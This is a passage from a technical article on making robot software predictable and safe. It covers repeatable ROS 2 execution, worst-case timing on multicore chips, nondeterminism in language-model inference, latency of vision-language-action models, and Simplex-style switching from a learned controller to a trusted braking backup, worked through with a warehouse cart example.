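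When messages have a fixed order, a node receiving data over a connection with no logical delay has to wait for any message that is late. That may be acceptable for a route planner, but a callback that stops the cart must not wait for a lost camera frame. Lingua Franca has a second type of connection that timestamps each message on arrival, which lets the node act at once but makes the order depend on chance again. A designer can also set a delay, detect any message that exceeds it and run recovery code.

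The tool rejects any ROS 2 program in which several nodes publish on the same channel, a callback blocks while waiting for a reply, or the set of nodes changes during operation. It also does not support some common features, including *actions*, which are long-running requests such as "drive to station 4", and *lifecycle nodes*, which other software can switch on and off in stages. Nav2 uses both throughout, so the cart's navigation software would need rewriting before the tool could convert it.

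### Repeatable simulation

A simulation is easier to make repeatable than a working robot because it can pause its clock while computations finish. *RSLCPP* (Sagmeister, Weinmann and colleagues, 2026) puts all the ROS 2 nodes into one process with a single event loop. The loop runs every ready callback in a fixed order and only then advances the simulated time to the next timer, so a slow computer takes longer to finish but produces the same result.

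To test this, they built a set of nodes that each kept a running number. Every callback changed the number in a way that depended on which callback it was, when it ran and what had run before, so swapping the order of two callbacks would change the final number. The callbacks also slept for random times of up to 20 milliseconds. They ran the test 100 times on each of six processors, and all 600 runs ended with the same numbers.

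Another test used KISS-ICP, a program that estimates a vehicle's movement from laser scans, on a recorded drive. With ordinary ROS 2, the estimate had the same error in every run on one desktop processor, but the error varied noticeably between runs on two server processors. A small ARM processor was too slow to keep up, so its estimate went badly wrong. With RSLCPP, the results were identical on all the processors.

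An engineer could use RSLCPP to replay a near miss in the aisle, change one line of code and see whether the cart now stops. But the simulated vehicle waits for the processor, so the ARM processor also gives the right answer, and a passed test does not show that it is fast enough for a real cart. RSLCPP can add artificial delays to imitate computing time, which helps if the engineer knows how long they should be. Sagmeister and colleagues intend it for research, debugging and automated tests, and do not claim that it makes working robots more deterministic.

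### How long a program can take

If a robot arm's control loop runs 1,000 times a second and its tip moves at 1 metre a second, the tip travels 1 millimetre between updates. If one update is 10 milliseconds late, the tip travels another 10 millimetres on the old command. If the late command was to stop at a table top, the tip hits the table.

Average times hide this problem because a 10-millisecond overrun once in a million updates raises the average by only about 10 nanoseconds, yet at 1 kHz it happens about every 17 minutes. Engineers therefore want the worst-case execution time, the longest time a piece of code can take on given hardware. Testing alone can't establish it because the longest run observed may not be the longest possible. A static analysis tool instead uses a model of the processor to calculate the time for every path through the program.

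Caches make this harder. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Suppose that a safety program checks 720 laser distances, with 10 processor cycles of arithmetic for each. Reading a distance takes 3 cycles if it is in the cache and 100 if it is not, and the processor runs at 1 GHz, so a cycle takes a nanosecond. If every read misses the cache, the check takes

$$720\times(10+100)=79{,}200\ \text{ns},$$

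or about 79 microseconds. If every read hits, it takes about 9. An analyst can do better than the first figure. The processor loads memory in blocks of 64 bytes, each of which holds 16 distances of 4 bytes, so if the list starts at the beginning of a block there are only 45 misses. The bound becomes

$$720\times10+45\times100+675\times3=13{,}725\ \text{ns},$$

or about 14 microseconds. This assumes that nothing pushes the data out of the cache halfway through, and that a miss never takes more than 100 cycles. On a processor with several cores, both assumptions can fail.

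Cores usually share a cache and always compete for main memory at some point. In *Taming Non-blocking Caches to Improve Isolation in Multicore Real-Time Systems*, Valsan, Yun and Farshchi (2016) gave each core its own portion of the shared cache and still measured a 21-fold increase in execution time, because the cores were competing for the registers that keep track of unfinished memory requests. In *Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore*, Bechtel and Yun (2019) slowed a program on its own core by a factor of more than 300 on a popular embedded board, with or without a divided cache. They wrote the interfering programs to cause as much delay as possible, so ordinary software would normally cause much less. Still, a factor of 300 would stretch the 14-microsecond check to about 4 milliseconds, which is four periods of a 1 kHz loop.

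Aviation regulators allow multicore processors despite their less predictable timing. Their guidance began with a 2014 position paper, CAST-32, which was revised as CAST-32A in 2016. AMC 20-193 replaced CAST-32A in Europe in 2022, and AC 20-193 replaced it in the United States in 2024. A manufacturer must identify the *interference channels*, the shared parts through which one core can delay another, and verify that its countermeasures work. It must also show that the software finishes in time with everything else running, unless it has shown that the platform properly isolates the programs from one another. Common countermeasures are limiting each core's memory traffic and switching off all but one core. Using a single core is simple to analyse, but it leaves three cores of a four-core processor unused.

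### Operating systems, networks and new hardware

An ordinary operating system may make an urgent task wait while it finishes something else. A real-time operating system runs the most urgent task that is ready and limits how long that task can wait to start. The main version of Linux has included a real-time option, PREEMPT_RT, since late 2024. With this option, an urgent task on well-configured hardware usually starts within about a tenth of a millisecond, though this figure has been measured, not proven.

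Priority scheduling can also fail to run an urgent task on time. In 1997 the Mars Pathfinder lander repeatedly reset itself because a low-priority weather task held a lock that an urgent task needed, while medium-priority tasks kept the weather task from running and releasing it. Engineers on Earth fixed this by switching on *priority inheritance*, under which a task that holds a lock temporarily gets the priority of the most urgent task waiting for that lock.

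Messages need time limits too. On ordinary Ethernet, a command to a motor may queue behind a camera image. In a time-triggered network, all devices share a clock and follow a timetable, so each message has its own slot. A slot goes unused when its device has nothing to send, and adding a device may require a new timetable. EtherCAT, a network common in industrial robots, avoids the queue by passing one frame through all the motor drives. Each drive reads its command and inserts its measurements as the frame goes by.

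Lee's PRET (precision-timed machines) project changes the processor itself. In a typical PRET design, several programs take turns, one instruction at a time, so a busy program cannot slow the others. Small memories managed directly by the software replace the cache, so the programmer knows how long each access takes. A single program runs more slowly than on a conventional chip, but total output can stay high if there are enough programs to fill the turns. The Berkeley designs have remained research processors, and none is a fast chip with a large software library that a robot maker could buy.

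Ptides, another of Lee's projects, fixes the order of messages between computers without requiring every program to take the same time. Each message carries the time $\tau$ on the sender's clock. If the network never takes longer than $d$ and the clocks never differ by more than $\varepsilon$, every message with a stamp up to $\tau$ has arrived by the time the receiver's clock shows

$$\tau+d+\varepsilon$$

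The receiver can then process the messages in order of their stamps. With $d=2$ milliseconds and $\varepsilon=0.1$ milliseconds, it waits 2.1 milliseconds, during which the cart rolls about 3 millimetres. Google independently used a similar idea in Spanner, its worldwide database. The method works only if both limits hold. If the network once takes 5 milliseconds, a message can arrive after the receiver has already acted on one with a later stamp.

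### How rounding changes a network's answer

Computers round most results of arithmetic with decimals, so the order of a sum can affect the answer. A standard 64-bit number has about 16 significant digits, and near $10^{20}$ the nearest values that it can represent are 16,384 apart. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ therefore changes nothing:

$$(0.1+10^{20})-10^{20}=0,\qquad 0.1+(10^{20}-10^{20})=0.1$$

A large neural network adds up billions of products for each answer, and a graphics processor (GPU) divides these sums among its cores. Libraries for neural networks usually fix the order in which they combine the partial sums, so the result does not depend on which core finishes first. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, therefore argues against the popular theory that language models give varying answers mostly because the cores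 finish in a random order. A short test program that multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU got exactly the same result each time.

The main cause, according to the post, is that servers process many people's requests together in batches whose size varies with demand. When a batch is large enough to keep every core busy, each core computes whole sums. When a batch is small, the software splits each sum among several cores to avoid leaving some idle, then adds the parts. This changes the rounding, so someone who sends the same request twice may get different answers because the number of other people's requests has changed.

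Thinking Machines gave a language model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The software always chose the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), so it made no random draws, but it still produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order however many requests it processes together, all 1,000 answers were identical.

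The fix slowed the software down. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on the standard software, 55 seconds on the first fixed version and 42 seconds after some improvement. Newer work has reduced the slowdown. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) tested matrix multiplication on three kinds of GPU. With NVIDIA's standard library, the result at every larger batch size tested differed from the result for a single request. A version that kept the order fixed gave the same result at all sizes up to 64. It added a few per cent to the multiplication time at the paper's main batch size. At sizes up to 16, versions tuned to each batch were 5 to 25% faster on two of the GPUs.

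### A model alone on a robot

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even when it handles one request at a time, as it normally would on a robot with its own GPU and no other users. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) repeatedly gave a model with 8 billion parameters the same prompt on an NVIDIA H100, one request at a time and without random draws. They tried three ways of arranging the calculation and got two different answers in four runs with the first, three in three runs with the second, and two in three runs with the third. In one case, a score changed from 24.625 to 24.5 at the 280th step, which put a different token in first place.

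Disabling one NVIDIA routine for the attention calculation and a reduced-precision number format called TF32 made every arrangement give a single answer. The test could not isolate the operation inside the routine that had caused the variation. It involved ten runs of one prompt on a data-centre GPU, so it provides little evidence of how often this happens on robot hardware. It does show that a language model's calculation does not always repeat exactly when the batch stays the same, so developers have to test for exceptions.

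For the cart, a change in the last digits would matter most when two options, such as "wait" and "take the other aisle", have nearly equal scores, because a rounding difference can then change the decision. In a model that outputs speeds directly, it would often change the output only slightly, although the difference can grow over repeated decisions.

Batch sizes can vary in robot systems too. A warehouse may run the planner for 50 carts on one server, where the number of simultaneous requests can affect the plan each cart receives. A single robot may also compute several candidate movements together and choose among them. The batch size is fixed if the robot always computes the same number of candidates, but it varies if the robot computes more in difficult situations.

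### Inference time on robot hardware

A repeatable answer is of little use to the cart if it comes too late. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) timed 18 vision-language-action models on two small computers suitable for robots, including NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Thor. On the Thor, one call took between 77 milliseconds and 6.3 seconds before optional optimisations. Models output several movements per call, but only 10 of 19 configurations produced at least the 20 movements a second that a simulated robot arm needs.

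The table lists these times alongside two measurements on the older Jetson Orin, one for π0.5 from *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (2026) and one for GR00T N1.6 from *vla.cpp* (2026). The last column shows how far a cart moving at 1.5 metres a second would travel during one call. Most of these models control arms, so the distances are only for scale.

| Model | Computer | Time per call | Cart travel |
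|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, optimised | Thor | 44 ms | 7 cm |
| X-VLA | Thor | 77 ms | 12 cm |
| π0.5, on Orin | Orin | 310 ms | 47 cm |
| π0.5, not optimised | Thor | 318 ms | 48 cm |
| GR00T N1.6 | Orin | about 470 ms | 70 cm |
| VLA-0 | Thor | 6.3 s | 9.5 m |

In Xu and colleagues' tests, the number of parameters explained at most 15% of the timing differences, and the number of repeated steps mattered much more. If a model generates its movements in $N$ steps that each take a time $t$, that part of the call takes about $Nt$. Generating movements as 208 tokens, one after another, takes up 99% of VLA-0's time. Models such as π0.5 instead refine random noise into the whole sequence of movements in a fixed number of steps.

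This affects both how long the model takes and how much that time varies. A model with a fixed number of steps does nearly the same work for every image. In four of the configurations, the number of tokens depended on the scene, and their times varied by 12% to 122% across 24 images. Those images all came from one simulated episode, so a busy warehouse could produce a wider range. A developer can cap the number of tokens, but then the model may have to act before it has finished its reasoning.

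None of these figures is a worst-case execution time. Xu and colleagues timed each configuration at most 100 times and reported the median. This is reasonable for comparing models but cannot reveal a delay that occurs once in a million calls, or about once in 12 hours of continuous calls at 44 milliseconds each. Their breakdown also shows where unexpected delays could arise. After optimisation, GR00T N1.7 spent 39% of its time preparing images and text on the CPU, and a third of that went on waking idle CPU threads.

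Optimisation can also change what the robot does. Compiling π0.5 combines its many small operations into one larger program. This made the model 2.5 times faster on the Thor, but it slightly altered the robot's movements and could in some cases flip a command to open or close the gripper. Storing the model's numbers with fewer digits caused further changes. Tests of the original model therefore do not fully cover the faster one.

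Even a constant delay can hurt a learned controller's performance. In *vla.cpp*, a robot spent 8% of its time waiting for predictions at the fastest setting and 73% at the slowest. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a controller that normally took 5 milliseconds to compute a movement. When the developers raised this to 60 milliseconds, the robot's motion became jerky and its performance fell substantially. They had not trained the controller with varying delays, and they suggest that robustness to delay needs more work.

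### What engineers can achieve today

The software of a small safety controller can fully satisfy the first premise. On the cart, the controller might compare laser distances with the stopping distance and cut the motor power if an obstacle is too close. Such a program can have fixed loops, a fixed order of arithmetic and no competing tasks, and it can run on a simple processor whose timing an analyst can model. Manufacturers also sell processors with two cores in *lockstep*, which carry out the same instructions and compare results, so that a stray bit flip in one core raises an alarm. These chips are far too small to run a large camera network, which limits what the controller can recognise.

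A full ROS 2 system can run in a repeatable order if its developers accept the restrictions on its design, and many existing nodes can already run in repeatable simulation. Proving that everything meets a deadline is harder, because dozens of nodes share several cores, a network and an operating system with millions of lines of code. A more realistic plan is to fix the order and time limits of the steps from the laser scanner to the brakes, and let the route display and data logging run when they can. The developers would then have to show that those other programs cannot delay the braking steps through a shared cache or network.

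A large network can give repeatable outputs on fixed hardware and software, with a fixed batch size and nondeterministic routines disabled. Qi and colleagues treat any change to the hardware, drivers or libraries as a new system that needs fresh checks. Repeatable outputs may be an unrealistic requirement for a complete robot, even under these conditions. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) distinguish four levels of agreement between repeated simulation trials: identical bits, the same outcome in each trial, the same overall success rate, and agreement within the expected statistical error. They use the last for their own claims, because tiny differences in images and calculations can build up as the robot acts on them.

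That level is enough to compare two controllers, but it would not satisfy Green's auditor. To reproduce exactly one of the cart planner's decisions five years later, the warehouse would have to keep the same GPU model, drivers and libraries, much as aircraft makers stockpile processors.

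## Switching from a learned controller to a trusted backup

The second premise was that a deterministic layer keeps the robot safe whatever commands the decision component sends. The best-known design for such a layer is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues proposed in 1994 so engineers could test new controllers on machines that must not fail. The new controller, today often a neural network, runs the machine most of the time, and a simpler one takes over before the machine reaches a state it cannot recover from.

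### Three parts and a recoverable set

The *unverified controller* performs well, but nobody has proved it safe. In the warehouse cart, it consists of the learned model and the planning software that follows the model's choices. The *backup controller* is simple enough for engineers to trust, and on the cart it only has to brake. The *decision module* checks the robot's state at regular intervals and connects one of the two controllers to the motors. The decision component, which is separate from this module, still chooses what the robot does next.

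The learned model needs no proof, so its developers can retrain it every week without weakening the guarantee, which depends only on the backup and on switching in time. Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), at NASA's Langley Research Center, give the same two conditions: the monitor must detect trouble early enough, and the backup must be trustworthy.

The switch to the backup must happen before the robot leaves the recoverable set, which contains every state from which the backup can still keep the robot safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checking whether the next state is safe would be too late, because machines have inertia. A cart half a metre from a worker and moving at 1.5 metres a second will not touch her in the next tenth of a second, but it will still hit her if it needs more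 than half a metre to stop.

### When the cart has to switch

Suppose that the cart takes $\tau=0.1$ seconds to react and then slows at $b=3$ metres per second squared. At $v=1.5$ metres a second it rolls 15 centimetres before the brakes act. Braking takes half a second at an average of 0.75 metres a second, which adds 37.5 centimetres:

$$d_{\text{stop}}=v\tau+\frac{v^2}{2b}=0.15+0.375=0.525\ \text{m}$$

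If the worker stands still, the recoverable set is every combination of distance and speed in which the distance is at least $d_{\text{stop}}$. But the module doesn't watch continuously. With ten laser scans a second, it might find the cart 53 centimetres away, just inside the set, and at the next scan find it 38 centimetres away, far outside. The rule must therefore allow for the distance covered in one decision period $T$:

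$$\text{switch if}\quad d<v\tau+\frac{v^2}{2b}+vT$$

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Switch below, with $T=0.1$ s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.09 m | 0.14 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.27 m | 0.37 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.525 m | 0.675 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 0.87 m | 1.07 m |

Nigam and Talcott (2023), in *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures*, separate two properties that an engineer has to prove. The module must check often enough that the robot cannot, between checks, enter a state from which the backup can't recover it. The backup must also return the robot to safety within a stated time, which is 0.6 seconds for the cart. Nigam and Talcott generate both proofs automatically from a symbolic model of the system.

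The rule works only if its assumptions about braking, the worker's movement and visibility are correct. If dust halves the braking to 1.5 metres per second squared, a cart that switches at 67.5 centimetres can still hit the worker at about 1.1 metres a second. If she walks towards it at 1.6 metres a second, she covers another 1.12 metres in the 0.7 seconds between the last check and standstill, so the cart has to switch at about 1.8 metres. If the shelves hide her until she is half a metre away, no switching rule can stop a cart travelling at 1.5 metres a second in time, because it is already outside the recoverable set when it first detects her. It would have to pass such gaps at no more than about 1.2 metres a second.

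### What each version has to prove

In the original Simplex design, engineers prove before the machine runs that the backup works from every state in the set. If the equations of motion and the limits are linear, they can use a standard method to calculate both the backup and the switching rule. Mehmood and colleagues note that no direct method exists for nonlinear machines, which they say has kept Simplex from being used more widely.

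A barrier certificate is one way to supply the proof. It is a function $h$ of the robot's state that is negative in every unsafe state and that cannot fall below zero while the backup is in charge. For the cart, $h=d-v^2/2b$ will do, because during braking the distance and the braking distance shrink together and $h$ stays constant. *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* derives the switching rule from the certificate automatically, using a Taylor expansion, which estimates a function's later value from its present rates of change. Over a look-ahead time $s$, with dots for rates of change,

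$$h(t+s)\approx h+\dot h\,s+\tfrac12\ddot h\,s^2$$

and the module switches if the result could be negative. On the cart, $s$ is 0.2 seconds, one decision period plus the reaction time. If the learned model holds its speed, $h$ falls by 0.3 metres in that time, which gives the same 67.5 centimetres as before. But the model might also speed up. If the motors can add 1 metre per second every second, $h$ falls by 0.43 metres, and the cart must switch at 80 centimetres. A guarantee that holds for any command has to use the larger figure.

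Neural Simplex, a 2019 version, requires the same proof that the backup is safe. In the traditional arrangement, the backup kept control permanently after a switch, whereas Neural Simplex returns control to the network once the danger has passed. It also retrains the network during operation so that the network proposes fewer unsafe actions. Its developers tested it on a simulated rover and a simulated artificial pancreas.

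Black-Box Simplex, by Mehmood and colleagues, does not require the backup to be proven safe. At every step, the decision module checks a complete plan made up of the learned controller's next command followed by the backup's commands for bringing the robot to a state where it can safely remain. If the plan passes, the module stores it and carries out the first command. If the plan fails or the check takes too long, the module continues with the last plan it stored.

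For example, suppose the cart is moving at 1.5 metres a second and is 70 centimetres from the worker. The model outputs a command to keep going for another tenth of a second. Doing so and then braking would take 67.5 centimetres, so the module accepts the command and stores the braking plan. At the next step the worker is 55 centimetres away, and the model outputs the same command. Following it and then braking would again take 67.5 centimetres, which is now too far, so the module rejects the command and carries out the stored braking plan. The cart brakes over 52.5 centimetres and stops 2.5 centimetres short of the worker.

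The safety proof assumes an accurate model of the robot and a safe first plan. The module replaces a plan only with another that has passed the check, so a safe plan is always available, even if both controllers are faulty. A module that rejected every proposal would also satisfy this theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the module never interferes if the learned controller's commands are always recoverable and the backup and the module are as good as possible.

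Mehmood and colleagues tested Black-Box Simplex only in simulation. In one test, twelve robots crossed a circle at once. The module rejected ten plans, and the closest pair came within 1.724 units of each other, against a required minimum of 1.7. In another test, simulated F-16 fighters flew towards the centre of a circle. The backup was a set of neural networks that the team had adapted from a system for two-aircraft encounters. When the networks alone controlled three aircraft, two came within 175 feet (53 metres) of each other. With Black-Box Simplex, the smallest separation was 1,602 feet for three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet for fifteen, against a required minimum of 1,500.

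Safety checks take computing time. For the ground robots, allowing for sensor noise or disturbances took about 2 milliseconds. The aircraft simulation ran 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. At that speed, checking a 30-second plan for fifteen aircraft one after another would take about 8 seconds, but the controllers choose a new command every 2 seconds. Late checks don't endanger the aircraft, but they reduce how much the learned controller is used.

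| Version | Proof needed beforehand | Work during operation |
|---|---|---|
| Original Simplex | The backup is safe throughout the recoverable set | Compare the state with the set |
| Neural Simplex | The same, and a safe rule for handing control back | Compare the state, retrain the network |
| Barrier-certificate Simplex | A certificate for the backup, from which the rule follows | Evaluate a formula |
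| Black-Box Simplex | The module's check is correct and the first plan is safe | Simulate a whole plan at every step |

### A pendulum and a rover on divided chips

A decision module is useless if the learned software can crash or delay it. Neural networks usually run on large operating systems such as Linux, which have unpredictable timing and many openings for an attacker. In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) at the Sant'Anna School in Pisa put the network and the trusted software on one chip but in separate virtual machines. A *hypervisor*, a small program that runs directly on the hardware, gives each virtual machine its own processor cores and memory. It also divides the cache and reserves memory bandwidth to limit interference between the cores. Three of the seven authors own shares in the company that makes the hypervisor.

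Their first machine is a pendulum that a motor must keep balanced upright. The state $x$ consists of two angles and their rates of change. Nobody can write down the exact recoverable set for this machine, so the researchers fitted an ellipsoid inside it,

$$x^{T}Px<1$$

where $P$ is a table of constants. The left side is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. The monitor computes it every 2 milliseconds and switches from the network to a simple linear controller at 1. It hands control back only at 0.1. When someone pushed the pendulum and the network made matters worse, the monitor switched, the backup restored the balance and the network resumed.

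The researchers left out a margin equivalent to the cart's extra 15 centimetres. In principle, the monitor should predict the next state, because one bad command could carry the pendulum past the ellipsoid's edge before the next check. They skipped this prediction to save computing time, since the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true set and the problem never arose in their experiments. They also varied the model's constants by 5% and found no point on the ellipsoid's edge from which the backup failed, though they say such sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee.

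In 10,000 measurements, the longest trip from the sensors through the network and back took 3.976 milliseconds, only 0.024 milliseconds less than the control period, and the true maximum could be longer. But the monitor also checks whether the network's answer is fresh and switches to the backup if it isn't, so a late answer reduces performance without making the robot lose its balance. This weakens the case for giving the network deterministic timing, provided the backup can always take over.

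The second machine is a four-wheeled rover, the AgileX Scout Mini, driving along a corridor. The trusted virtual machine controls the laser scanner and motors, so the neural network cannot reach the motors directly. The other virtual machine controls the camera and internet connection. Three zones surround the rover. The trusted software caps the speed at 1.5 metres a second in the outermost zone and 1 metre a second in the middle one. These caps change the command without switching controllers. In the innermost zone, the rover stops until a person confirms that it may continue.

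The researchers drove the rover at a wall at nearly its top speed of 3 metres a second, and it stopped in time. A cardboard box thrown in front of it triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond scan. They also imitated an attack by doubling the network's speed commands to 2 metres a second. The rover weaved, but the zones slowed it down and it reached the end without a collision or an emergency stop.

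These tests support the second premise for obstacles ahead, but the evidence is weaker for obstacles to the side. The researchers made the side zones small because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor 2 metres wide. They justified this partly by the network's normal limit of 1 metre a second, so the guarantee does not cover every command the network could send. The trusted machine also ran a reduced Linux in these tests, not the real-time system used for the pendulum.

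### Safe-ROS and the 5-centimetre rule

Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, applied formal verification to the same model of rover. They were designing for inspections at a UK nuclear site. Their one safety requirement was that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. Ordinary navigation software drives the rover between inspection points. A separate program, which they call an agent because it acts on explicit beliefs, reads the laser scans. It has a single plan: if it believes an obstacle is too close, it sends a stop signal and records the belief that the robot has stopped. A third program, the interceptor, sits between the navigation software and the motors. After a stop signal, it replaces every speed command with zero.

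They verified two parts. For the agent they used a model checker and showed that

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\textit{too close}\rightarrow\mathbf{F}\,\textit{stopped})$$

Here $\mathbf{G}$ means "always" and $\mathbf{F}$ means "eventually". The formula means that whenever the agent believes it is too close, it later believes it has stopped. The requirement was to stop immediately, but the model checker cannot express time limits, so a stop an hour later would also satisfy the formula. The agent also adds the belief "stopped" right after sending the signal, without measuring the wheels, so the proof covers the agent's logic but not the robot's motion.

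The interceptor was modelled in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof tool. Dafny automatically verified that the model outputs zero speed when a stop is in force and otherwise passes commands through unchanged. The program on the robot is in Python, so the proof applies to it only as far as the model matches it. The two may differ in how a stop ends. According to the paper, normal driving resumes when no new stop signals arrive, whereas the Dafny model keeps the stop in force until a message cancels it. Both pass commands through until the first stop signal arrives, so they could not distinguish a crashed agent from a clear path. A design that required a regular all-clear message would stop the robot if the agent crashed.

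In a simulated nuclear waste store, the agent stopped the robot so often that the researchers had to adjust the navigation software to keep the robot away from the walls. Even then, the agent stopped it several times. In the laboratory, the researchers moved cones and barrels from their mapped positions, some while the robot was driving, and the robot stopped every time it detected one within the threshold. They do not report how many trials they ran.

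With the warehouse cart's brakes and ten checks a second, 5 centimetres would be enough room to stop only at speeds below about 0.2 metres a second. The agent's code compares 5 centimetres with the shortest laser range, which is measured from the scanner, so if the bumper extends past the scanner, the gap in front of it would be even smaller.

Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that they did not verify the sensors, message delays, motors, operating system or ROS. The two systems also share a computer and a laser scanner, but should have separate ones in a final version. A hardware cut-off could do the agent's present job, so the benefit of using an agent would come from more complex behaviour, such as returning to a door. They also warn that a stopped robot is not necessarily safe, for example if it is somewhere hazardous.

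### Two designs outside the laboratory

The US Air Force has used the same idea on its F-16 fighters since 2014, with the pilot as the unverified controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System predicts the path of an escape manoeuvre and compares it with a stored terrain map. When the predicted path is about to touch the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at about 5 g, and then returns control to the pilot. It has saved more than ten aircraft. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and his jet dived at over 600 knots until the system pulled it out.

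The system's designers put doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second, and preventing collisions third. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and they would switch off a system that kept taking the controls. It therefore acts later than a pilot normally would, which keeps false alarms rare but leaves little room for error in the map or the aircraft's estimated position. It does not avoid other aircraft, and it cannot help a pilot who is already too low for the manoeuvre.

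NVIDIA's driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs two complete systems in parallel: Alpamayo, a learned model that turns camera images into a driving path, and a conventional stack whose steps engineers can trace. Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive, said in his January 2026 keynote at the CES trade show that a "policy and safety evaluator" chooses between them. Alpamayo drives when the evaluator rates it as very likely to handle the situation safely, and otherwise the car falls back on the conventional stack.

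This resembles Simplex, but the switch depends on confidence rather than on whether the backup can still recover the system. The cart's module uses only the distance, the speed and the brakes, so it doesn't have to assess the learned model. An evaluator that judges whether a model is interpreting a junction correctly can be wrong, and Huang gave no figures for how often it is. The conventional stack is also far more complicated than a brake, so it is harder to prove safe.

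### The cost of switching early

Defining the recoverable set cautiously makes the robot worse at its job. If the cart's engineers assume that the floor is always dusty, the cart must switch to the backup at 1.05 metres instead of 0.675 metres, even though the floor is usually clean. It will then stop for pallets that the learned model would have steered around. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that frequent needless stops do not resolve the conflict between safety and usefulness, and recommends that tests report false alarms and completed tasks as well as successful recoveries.

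Better calculations can recover some of the lost performance. In the four-aircraft simulation by Mehmood and colleagues, the original avoidance system kept the jets at least 5,342 feet apart. Black-Box Simplex let them pass 1,600 feet apart, with smaller detours, because it overrode a command only when the whole plan failed. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) likewise treats the switching time as something to optimise, as long as a certified recovery is still possible. Another approach is to keep several backups. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) calculates the safe region for current conditions rather than the worst case, and picks the backup that recovers fastest so the main controller can return sooner.

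A related problem arises when a safety layer latches, keeping control after a single alarm. Shojaei (2026), in *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, simulated a spacecraft with a learned controller that adapts to faults. When an actuator started to push the wrong way, the learned controller recovered in 97.8% of cases within its training range, while a conventional controller that did not account for faults never recovered. But a latching layer could shut out the learned controller even when it was able to recover. To fix this, Shojaei combined a recovery deadline with an intervention rule that accounts for the adaptation. The learned controller then kept control 94.5% of the time, and the layer still caught the cases in which the controller failed to recover.

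The deadline comes from *split conformal prediction*, a way of turning past results into a limit with a stated error rate. In its basic form, an engineer records $n$ recovery times and sorts them from shortest to longest. To let at most a fraction $\alpha$ of new recoveries overrun, the engineer takes the time at position

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 199 recorded recoveries and $\alpha=0.01$, the deadline is the 198th. If a new recovery comes from the same conditions, it will meet this deadline with a probability of at least 99%. A controller that is still struggling after that is probably not going to recover, so the layer takes over.

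That condition is easy to break. For faults beyond the training range, Shojaei's controller recovered only 57 to 67% of the time even after retraining, and times recorded for familiar faults would be little help in predicting recovery from such faults. One response is to adjust the switching threshold during operation. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, do this according to the errors they observe in a learned safety predictor. Such methods control how often errors happen over a long run, so the cart stopping a centimetre too close and the cart hitting the worker at full speed would each count as one error. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) cautions that these methods must also control how bad the errors are.

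Setting a deadline for the learned model to correct itself also helps only when there is time to wait. A spacecraft pointing in the wrong direction may have minutes. The cart travels 15 centimetres in every tenth of a second it waits, so near a person it should follow the older rule and switch to the backup at once.

### Switching back and forth

Switching between two controllers can be unstable even when each works well alone. Suppose the backup brakes the cart at 67.5 centimetres and returns control to the learned model at 68. The learned model speeds up, the backup brakes again, and the cart lurches towards the worker while its heavy bin slides about. The usual remedy is a wider gap between the two thresholds, like the thresholds of 1 and 0.1 for the pendulum. The backup might still brake at 67.5 centimetres but return control only when the way is clear for 1.5 metres.

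More backups mean more opportunities for this problem. Engineers measure how far a machine is from balance with a Lyapunov function $V$, a quantity that acts like energy and shrinks while a working controller is active. Each controller has its own, so changing controllers can make the measure jump, by at most some factor $\mu$. If $V$ shrinks by 5% at every update and a switch can raise it by 50%, the controller has to stay in charge for $N$ updates, where

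$$1.5\times0.95^{N}<1,$$

which requires at least 8. At 20 updates a second that is 0.4 seconds between switches. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) builds this trade-off into its switching rule and proves that the machine still recovers by a set deadline. The proof covers linear systems and switches among known backups. A neural network offers no such function $V$, so the safety argument for handing control back to it has to rest on the module catching it again in time.

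### The module that everything depends on

Simplex requires engineers to verify the decision module instead of the learned model, and a fault in that module can disable the whole scheme. The standard reply is that the module is small. On the cart it compares two numbers, and in Safe-ROS the agent has one plan, so a tool can check every case, which isn't possible for a network with billions of parameters.

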